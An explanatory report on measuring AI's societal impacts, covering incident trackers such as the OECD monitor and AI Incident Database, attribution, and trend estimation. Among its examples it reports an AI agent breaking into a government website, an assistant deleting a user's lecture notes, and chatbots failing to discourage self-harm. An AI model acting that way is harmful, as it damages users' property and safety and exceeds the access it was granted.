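# Continuous Monitoring of AI Capabilities and Societal Impacts: Data, Attribution and Measurement

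## What is continuous monitoring of AI, and what does it measure?

Continuous monitoring of AI is the repeated measurement of the same quantities by a stable method, often enough to show change while people can still act on it. The quantities include what AI systems can do, how many people and firms use them and for what, how often they cause harm, and how they alter work, health and public life. Central banks already follow monthly inflation figures in this way, and health agencies follow weekly counts of infections. AI is difficult to monitor because models and their uses change within months, and most surveys, studies and official statistics take longer than that to appear.

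The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. Later that year Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the report's chair and two of its lead writers, announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because a yearly report could not keep up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had been a novelty of uncertain importance in January, but millions of people used them every day by the time of the update.

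### From capability to outcome

A capability is something a model can do, usually as shown in a test. Deployment is the step in which a company builds the model into a product and releases it to users. Use is what people do with the product and how often. Outcomes are the consequences, such as time saved, jobs lost or created, or money refunded to the wrong person. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, similarly divide information about deployed AI into the integration of models into applications, the use of those applications, and their impacts and incidents. They want governments to link these three kinds of information because tests before release cannot fully predict effects that depend on how people and institutions behave.

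Customer service is a good example because researchers have measured several links of its chain. At the capability end, τ-bench tests how an AI agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the scoring compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in, for example with the right flight cancelled or the right item exchanged. Even if a new model doubles the old one's score, customers may notice no difference. The shop may still run the old model, or it may send the new one only a few kinds of request, or customers may ask for a human straight away.

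*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran on its marketplace Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent, which answered standard requests while they handled everything else. Another 345 workers answered all their chats themselves. Only 5.8 percent of the 680,676 chats were standard enough for the agent. Those chats took 16.8 percent less time. Customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale but came back with the same problem about as often as before. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2 percent, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly.

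So someone who watched only the chats meant for the agent would have reported much faster and less pleasant service, and someone who watched the company's totals would have reported slightly faster service of the same quality. Both would have been right. The small share of eligible chats explains part of the difference. The rest comes from a side effect: workers with an agent to help them paid more attention to their remaining chats, which became 1.8 percent shorter and earned ratings 0.091 points higher. By rough arithmetic, more than half of the overall gain in speed came from chats that the agent never touched. (The agent dates from 2024, so the figures are a better guide to how effects travel along the chain than to how well such agents work now.)

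Staffing is the next link in the chain. The consultancy Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in the autumn of 2025 and found that 31 percent had made or were planning layoffs in response to AI, while 85 percent were widening the duties of their human agents. In the same survey, 63 percent were shrinking their frontline staff gradually by not replacing people who left. A statistical series that counted only layoffs would miss these reductions. The survey relies on what managers told a firm that sells them advice, and payroll records could differ.

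The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for also appears across occupations. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) measured capability and use separately for nine occupations, using the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks to compare them. The share of test scenarios that an AI agent could carry out was larger than the share whose tasks appeared regularly in real conversations with chatbots. Some of that gap is probably because the agent ran on a model from 2026, while the conversations came from a collection that goes back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

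Capability and outcomes also diverge for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, productivity effects take time to build up, and researchers then need time to collect the data. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) traces much of the uncertainty about AI's economic impact to tests that match real economic tasks poorly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that test scores alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

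### Testing a model, watching a product, monitoring a society

"Monitoring" often refers to something narrower than this, and "evaluation" to something narrower still. An evaluation tests one system at one time, typically before release and under controlled conditions. It can show that a customer-service model handles refunds correctly in 90 of 100 trials, but not what the model does after the next update or with customers who behave differently from the simulated ones.

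Companies therefore keep measuring after release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a firm that tracks, for each agent, how many customers need no human help, how many problems the agent resolves, and how customers score it against expert human staff. Revising the agent for customers with overdue loans raised its satisfaction score by 40 percentage points, but the best version still trailed the human experts by 23.6 points. These are good measures for running the product, but they don't show whether the borrowers ended up less in debt, what happened to the human staff, or how agents at other lenders compare.

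*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts this kind of product monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether a system still functions as intended to whether it has large-scale impacts on people. The paper covers only the system and the components around it, and explicitly excludes adoption, social indicators and economic trends. Even within that scope, it describes validated methods as nascent. Monitoring across the whole economy and society also measures what the paper excludes, and it needs data on many companies' products, including products whose makers publish nothing.

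### What makes a series comparable

A series of figures shows change over time only if every figure measures the same thing. That requires a fixed definition, method and population, and AI makes all three hard to keep constant.

Every count of AI incidents depends on what qualifies as one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such an incident. If a record covers only incidents one year and adds hazards the next, its total will probably rise even if nothing else has changed.

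Differences in method can matter just as much. Somerstep and colleagues estimated that people use AI for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 percent of occupations. In an earlier study, the AI company Anthropic estimated about 4 percent. The two teams used different collections of conversations, different software to match conversations to tasks, and different thresholds for counting a task. Putting both estimates on one chart would make it look as though the share had fallen by about 90 percent.

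Most knowledge about AI use comes from the records of AI platforms, which cover only their own users. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares this to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. A platform's user base also shifts. If programmers sign up in one year and pensioners in the next, the average conversation changes even if no individual's habits do. The product changes too, so "daily use of a chatbot" may mean something different in June than in January if the company has replaced the model in between.

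One remedy is to write down exactly what will be counted before counting begins. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that specifies four things: who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. Its worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these, per calendar year, an AI system encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. The wording is clumsy, but it makes it very unlikely that two analysts working a year apart would accidentally count different things.

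### Exposure, harm rate and reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur, such as the number of users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the harm divided by the exposure. The reporting rate is the share of actual harmful events that end up in a given record. The number of events in any record is the product of the three:

recorded events = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

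Suppose a shop's AI agent handles a million chats in a year and gets a refund wrong in one chat out of 1,000. A tenth of the affected customers complain, so the shop receives 100 complaints. The next year the agent handles three million chats and gets a refund wrong in one out of 2,000, but a fifth of the affected customers complain because the shop has added a complaints button. Complaints triple to 300 even though the agent's error rate per chat has halved.

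To separate the three factors, an analyst needs a measure of exposure. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents by the autonomous miles on record with California's motor vehicle department. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most other harms, such data do not exist or are not public. Counting users would not always be enough, because a person who has never used a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by an AI system. Parikh and colleagues insist for this reason that not using AI is different from not being exposed to it.

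### Counterfactuals and attribution

Attribution means estimating how much of an outcome is due to AI, compared with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system or without its use. If researchers have no counterfactual, a fall in customer ratings after an AI agent is introduced could just as well be due to late deliveries that month. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from something comparable. The Taobao experiment used workers who were randomly assigned to work without an agent and served the same marketplace in the same weeks as those who had one.

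Attributing a single event requires different evidence from attributing a change in a population. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent caused one customer's loss reads the chat log, the order history and the refund policy. A researcher who wants to know how much agents have changed losses among all customers compares groups or periods that differ in their use of agents and in as little else as possible. Proving one case doesn't show how common such cases are, and measuring an average effect, however well, doesn't identify the people affected. For example, Wang and colleagues can show that ratings fell by 0.412 points in the eligible chats, but not which of the unhappy customers would have been just as unhappy with a human. The total can also stay flat even though many people were harmed, because other people gained.

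The counterfactual is much harder to find for a whole society. Everyone often gets a new system at about the same time, so no group is left unaffected, and people who use AI affect people who do not. The same problem arose on a small scale at Taobao, where the agent freed workers' attention and so changed even the chats it could not take. Those chats were therefore not a clean comparison group. Parikh and colleagues recommend following groups of people over years and studying what happens when a platform alters its safety filters or a government changes the rules.

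### The 2021 proposal

Much of the case for public monitoring of AI goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who were then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively. They argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments even though both had developed for years in open research that anyone could have followed. They also argued that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy but relied on occasional meetings of experts to follow AI, and that these meetings were too slow.

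Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Their main example was bias in facial analysis. The *Gender Shades* project had shown in 2018 that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 NIST had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to be run continuously rather than as single audits, because companies keep updating their systems. They wanted governments to track not only deployed products but also research activity, progress on standard tests, and who controlled the talent, data and computing power. The pilot projects they suggested included a national record of harms from AI and figures on its adoption by sector. They also warned that a measurement office's findings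 might never reach the people making decisions.

The proposal would generally have governments test what any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal information. This limit later proved important because the data on exposure is in those internal records. Three years after the proposal, Stein and colleagues urged governments to ask companies for the size of their user base and for usage by sector, region and purpose.

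Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful products unchecked, surprised legislators would write hurried laws, and the private sector would set up measurement schemes that served its own interests. The last prediction has partly come true, whatever the companies' motives. Prominent studies of how people use chatbots come from OpenAI and Anthropic, Clark's employer at the time, and rely on conversations that outsiders cannot inspect.

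Public monitoring of AI now includes databases of incidents, official surveys of business use, and legal duties in the EU and California for some developers to report serious incidents. The US government also has a centre for AI safety in the Commerce Department, whose staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News in *AP sources* (2026). No regular official series yet combines such surveys with the providers' own usage data, but Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes one in the form of an index of AI use by sector and region.

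## How do AI incident trackers work?

An AI incident tracker is a public record of events in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it. Most entries start with a news article, about a scam or a crash for example, that software or a volunteer finds and adds to the record. The founder of one tracker, the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would also contribute their own cases. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that this has not happened as planned, largely because a company's written account of harm can be used against it in court.

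A case from Taiwan shows how two trackers can treat the same event differently. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the group allegedly used voice-cloning technology to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people. The OECD's automated monitor had an entry on what appears to be the same scam by mid-September. Editors of the AI Incident Database added the scam as a single incident in mid-November.

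### The OECD monitor, step by step

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) entered its first phase in 2023. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that runs once a day. It starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles daily. (Elsewhere the OECD cites more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources.) Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event" and tags it with the concepts they mention. AIM receives only events with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars or facial recognition. If an insurer's algorithm wrongly rejects a claim and no article mentions the algorithm, AIM never receives the case.

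About 1,000 events a day pass this filter, and two language models from OpenAI sort them. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. The larger one, GPT-4o, labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

Because a summary can be misleading, the models then classify each article from its own text, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event that looked like an incident in the summary is relabeled a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, the pipeline drops the event. This vote can't correct a mistake that all the articles share, for instance because they copied the same agency report.

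Another model, o3-mini, then writes a title and a short description and fills in fields such as country, type of harm, severity and affected groups. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. It does this when the entry goes online, so later reporting does not automatically correct the entry.

To avoid listing the same event twice, the software turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares two vectors A and B by their cosine similarity:

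similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one and uses o3-mini to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Each daily run covers events from one to four days earlier, which gives newspapers time to report and Event Registry time to group the articles. The OECD acknowledges that articles that appear later are likely to become a separate entry.

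The methodology page gives the output of this process as around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure fits the recent totals. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026 and about 19,660 by 6 December, an increase of about 30 a day. The total can also fall. It dropped from about 17,629 on 15 September to about 17,048 three days later, perhaps because someone had merged or removed entries. Anyone charting the total should therefore keep dated copies.

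The method has also changed. Until November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning techniques, and the OECD has since been reclassifying the early entries with language models. Two further categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", now appear in the explanations that accompany each entry but not in the published method, so the OECD has evidently revised its instructions to the models again.

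### Editors, volunteers and a tracker built on another tracker

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with them. The database accepts any event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The editors file all reports about the same incident under one number. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026. The database's *About* page credits 3,336 of them, more than half, to Daniel Atherton, the lead editor and one of only two people it lists as incident editors.

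This makes the database slower and smaller than AIM. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, up from Atherton's count of 108 for November to January. By mid-November, incident numbers had reached 1828, which means about two new incidents had been added a day since the end of July. The delay between an incident and its entry in the database varies widely. An autonomous bus crash into a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026 was added within a week, whereas a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 was added almost five years later.

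The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and collects no events of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists five classifications: severity, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad area of risk and narrower area of risk. The tracker makes the database easier to analyse but has all the same gaps. According to *Incident Tracker* (2025), the project changed its severity scale from 0 to 10 to 1 to 5 and reclassified every incident at the same time, so that old and new scores would remain comparable.

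The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), requires a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". It therefore counts as incidents some events that the OECD would call hazards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that such databases depend on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations.

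| Tracker | Source | What one entry stands for | Severity | Speed | Size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor (AIM) | News articles that software selects | A group of articles about one incident or hazard | A language model assigns it | Daily, for events one to four days old | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (6 December) |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles, that editors check | An event of harm or near harm, sometimes several related events | No single scale covers the whole database | From days to years after the event | Numbers up to 1828 (16 November) |
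| MIT tracker | Reports in the AI Incident Database | Same as in the AI Incident Database | A language model gives 1 to 5 for each of ten types of harm | Occasional updates | At most that of the AI Incident Database |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | A public event that causes or could cause harm | – | As volunteers add entries | – |

(A dash means unknown.)

### Incident, hazard or neither

In early December 2026, AIM listed a smaller romance scam from Taiwan. Someone had sent AI-generated photos to an 81-year-old man in Miaoli and asked him for money, supposedly for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the images as fake and stepped in before he lost anything. AIM labelled the case an incident.

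Under the OECD's own definitions, the event looks more like a hazard. An incident requires actual harm, and *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) explicitly classifies near misses as hazards. Financial loss would count as harm to property, but there was no loss. The explanation generated by AIM's software is that the AI system led to an "attempted harm", but the definitions include no such category.

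The entry does not mention any distress, and the explanation does not rely on any. The label would still be defensible if the man was badly shaken when he found out that the relationship was fake, because Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health.

If the man had transferred the money, the case would clearly be an incident, because the definition includes harm that an AI system leads to only indirectly. If the scammer had used stolen photos of a real person and no AI, the case would be neither an incident nor a hazard. An article about how the bank trains its staff to spot fake images would also be neither, and AIM would probably file it as complementary information. The AI Incident Database could accept the case whether or not the man lost money, because its definition includes near harm.

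AIM does not treat near misses consistently. In November, the OECD list included a Tesla Cybercab that had run red lights with a passenger on board. AIM labelled this a hazard, in line with the definitions, because nobody was hurt. It labelled as an incident a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which is defensible because he was without them for a time before he recovered them. AIM also labelled as an incident a 4 December entry about US officials who allegedly obstructed investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. That label is harder to defend, because the entry describes no AI system that had harmed anyone, and AIM labelled another story about chip smuggling a hazard on the same day.

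AIM's hazard category is broad enough to include public statements about AI. In early December, its hazards included warnings about AI by the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In September, they included an open letter about AI in mathematics from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, and a promise by two AI companies to slow down. These labels are defensible, because Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents. But the number of hazards then depends partly on how often prominent people talk about AI. Of the 20 newest entries on 6 December, 12 were hazards and eight were incidents, so a combined count of the two may be a poor measure of harm.

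### Double counts and missing cases

AIM's grouping step regularly misses duplicates. On 4 December it created two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price, which both articles attributed to fears that AI would break the encryption behind it. Within two days, AIM also created entries for stories about a Binance research fund, a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, and the cost of new security for banks, all prompted by the same worry. These are different news stories, but someone counting dangers would count them as one.

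The four-day window causes another kind of duplicate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. When the government announced a new AI regulator in November, AIM created an entry for the breach dated November. A monthly chart would show the breach five months late, and twice if AIM had also listed it in June. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to happen often, since articles about an incident can appear months or years later.

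They also found many composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than a single event. One AIM entry from December covers all AI-enabled fraud in Brazil, with losses of up to R$57.8 billion a year. Another covers a rise in AI-written phishing emails in Hungary. Each counts as one incident in the total, the same as the entry on the professor's lecture notes.

Human editors avoid many of these mistakes, but they still have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. When two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart in March 2026, the AI Incident Database gave each crash its own incident number. It used a single number for all 20,000 alleged victims of the Taiwanese scam ring. Both decisions are reasonable, but they leave a count of incidents without a clear unit. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, especially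 when harm from one model is spread over many people or products.

Missing cases are probably the bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions an event must meet before it appears in a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, a record must survive, the record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining events met each successive condition, fewer than 2 percent would end up in the database.

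Trackers are also likely to miss harm that is slow or spread thinly over many people, even if it is large in total. A shocking answer from an American chatbot spreads online within hours, and the company may confirm it in a statement. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. None of the applicants can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

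While looking at fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that had received little attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, but the search suggests that editors normally miss many cases that similar efforts elsewhere would find. AIM takes in news from all over the world, but it assigned 11 of its 20 newest entries on 6 December to the United States or the United Kingdom. Incidents may in fact be somewhat more common there, as both countries have many AI companies and users.

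Near misses are scarce for a different reason, which is that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, because they can reveal a dangerous condition before anyone gets hurt. Newspapers have little reason to report that an AI agent almost deleted a customer's records, and the company involved has even less reason to disclose it. The only clear near miss among the 20 newest AIM entries was the scam in Miaoli, which AIM had labelled an incident.

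### Do coders and databases agree?

If two experts read the same report and classify it differently, a trend in the classifications may reflect who did the coding. MIT tested this in 2026 by asking two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify ten incidents independently. For the severity scores and the EU risk levels it used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

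The weighted kappa score counts each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers reached 0.56 for the EU risk level but only 0.31 for severity, which means their weighted disagreement on severity was 69 percent of what chance would produce. Incomplete reports and differences in experience probably contributed. The result comes from only two reviewers and ten incidents, but it is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a small rise in average severity.

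The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint answers, which MIT used to grade eight language models. On severity, several models agreed with the joint answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline in all five classifications.

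MIT concludes that the models are about as accurate as human experts, but this may overstate their accuracy. The team tested its instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. The comparison also favours the models, since two people's considered joint answer is easier to match than one person's first impression. MIT plans a larger study in which it will set some incidents aside for checking.

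No one seems to have formally tested how well the databases agree. The closest thing to a test is a study by Mengesha and colleagues, who searched both AIM and the AI Incident Database for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm. For 2025, they found 77 matching entries in AIM and 12 in the AI Incident Database. After duplicates and composite stories were removed, AIM's 77 entries yielded three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had six, although it contains less than a sixth as many incidents overall.

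## What does a rising incident count show?

Every large record of AI incidents has grown quickly in recent years. The AI Incident Database gained fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, but 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, has much higher totals. It added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, and Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

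These figures could have risen in the same way if AI were exactly as safe as before and people used more of it, or if journalists had become more interested in its failures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adds a count of 149 for 2023, presents the AI Incident Database series under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". In percentage terms, growth was steady, at 56 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025. The paper also treats the curve as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than they can assure its safety, which may be true but can't be inferred from the curve alone.

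### Breaks in the records

Part of the rise may come from changes in how the trackers work. AIM switched to language models in November 2024, so its counts for 2022 and 2025 were made with different methods. The counts for the early years may still be too low after the OECD finishes reclassifying its older entries. If it relabels only the entries that the old software selected, it can remove false alarms but can't recover incidents that the software missed, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

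The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which it attributes to limited data collection, not a real decline in incidents. Charts often start in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. For example, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious users of AI had grown eightfold since 2022. The low 2022 count probably exaggerates that growth but cannot explain all of it.

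On AIM's page in June 2026, the OECD noted that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seemed to be getting more attention. That share can fall while incidents rise, because AI news also includes stock prices, product launches and elections. If the number of AI stories quadruples while incidents triple, the share falls by a quarter. The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts media reports into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's proportion of the coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme with a declining proportion may still produce more incidents every month if the total grows fast enough.

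AIM's combined total of incidents and hazards can also rise when someone installs a safety system. In late June 2026, its hazards included cameras in Germany that help lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and an app by Mexican students that predicts forest fires. The software's explanation for listing the app was that it "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident", which is close to the opposite of a hazard.

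### One count, many explanations

Even if a tracker's method stayed the same, its count would be the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting rate. The table starts from a year in which people use an AI system a million times, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and the tracker records a tenth of the harmful events. It then gives five possible versions of the second year, and the count triples in each.

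| | Uses | Harm rate | Harmful events | Reporting rate | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Only use grows | 3 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Only reporting grows | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| The system becomes safer | 4 million | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| The system becomes more dangerous | 1 million | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
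| It becomes more dangerous and reporting declines | 2 million | 3 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |

Whether incidents are growing faster than exposure can depend on which measure of exposure is used. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports that 8.7 percent of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2 percent in 2025, an increase by a factor of 2.3. Yearly additions to the AI Incident Database grew by a factor of 2.4 over the same period, so by this measure incidents grew only about as fast as adoption.

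Dividing by ChatGPT's user numbers gives a different result. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was even within each year, the average for 2025 was about 2.6 times the average for 2024, while recorded incidents grew by a factor of less than 1.6. Incidents per user would then have fallen by about 40 percent. Neither denominator fits well, because the database mixes chatbots with self-driving cars, facial recognition and fake videos.

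The reporting rate is even harder to estimate, because it can rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that public attention to AI increases reporting, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on AI as an example.

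When the reporting rate is unknown, an analyst can calculate the range of actual events for every plausible rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this for incident databases, using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose an analyst knows only that a record captures between 5 and 20 percent of harmful events in any year. The 100 recorded events in the table then represent 500 to 2,000 actual events, and the 300 represent 1,500 to 6,000. The actual number of harmful events could therefore have fallen by as much as a quarter or grown as much as twelvefold.

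If the reporting rate is unknown but the same in both years, however, actual harm has tripled. A constant bias cancels out when the two years are compared, so a trend can be more reliable than either year's count. But it is hard to know whether the bias stayed constant. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a topic, to separate surges of attention from changes in risk. This should help when attention surges for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a product launch, but it helps less when a real wave of harm prompted the searches.

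### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues built their framework around this comparison of trends. It starts with their four-part template for monitoring questions, SORT: among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]? The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, usually consecutive years.

The quality of each estimate depends on the available evidence, which the framework divides into four tiers:

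- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that companies must file by law.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources into an estimate.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is to abstain, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

In this scheme, incident databases usually provide only a minimum estimate of harm, since actual harm cannot be lower than the harm recorded if the records are correct. Overall confidence is limited to that of the weaker estimate, whether harm or exposure, so excellent data on harm cannot make up for a guess about exposure.

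The directions of the harm rate and of exposure then determine the class:

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rises | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs targeted protection for those still exposed |
| Harm rate falls | Mitigating: needs close monitoring | Receding: current strategy can continue |

A fifth class, Unclassifiable, covers cases in which the analyst cannot determine one of the directions.

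Because a small error could move a case from one cell to another, Mengesha and colleagues simulate the uncertainty. The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 8 million. A computer then draws many random sets of values from these ranges and calculates two trends for each set:

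exposure trend = ln(exposure in year 2 / exposure in year 1)

harm-rate trend = ln(harm in year 2 / harm in year 1) − exposure trend

The logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, so a doubling and a halving are equally far from zero. If either trend lies between −0.05 and 0.05, a change of less than roughly 5 percent in either direction, the draw counts as Unclassifiable. Otherwise, the signs of the two trends determine which of the four cells it falls in.

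The last step makes the result more cautious. For each of the two trends, the program takes the share of draws in which the trend rises and the share in which it falls, and subtracts the smaller from the larger. It multiplies the two differences to get the total weight for the four cells, and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable. If the harm rate rose in half of the draws and fell in the other half, the four cells would get no weight.

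### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users seek support. Whether a chatbot caused a particular death is a separate question. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025.

AIM's matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but these covered only one individual case in the first year and three in the second. In the AI Incident Database, the number of people or conversations harmed rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two composite entries. One was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the company's decision to publish it raised the apparent harm by a factor of thousands.

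The better estimate is based on the same disclosure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used the first figure.

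To estimate exposure, they also needed the number of Americans who use any chatbot. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that about 18 percent were in the United States, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms. This gave about 34 million people a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For December 2025, 0.15 percent of that total is about 365,000 people a week. They counted one conversation per person per week and added up the months, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

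To estimate harm, they needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They based it on OpenAI's published test results for successive models, though some results appeared only in charts or as relative changes. They assumed 60 percent from January 2024 to July 2025, 20 percent in August and September 2025 (after the release of GPT-5), and 8 percent from October (after an update to GPT-5).

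| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

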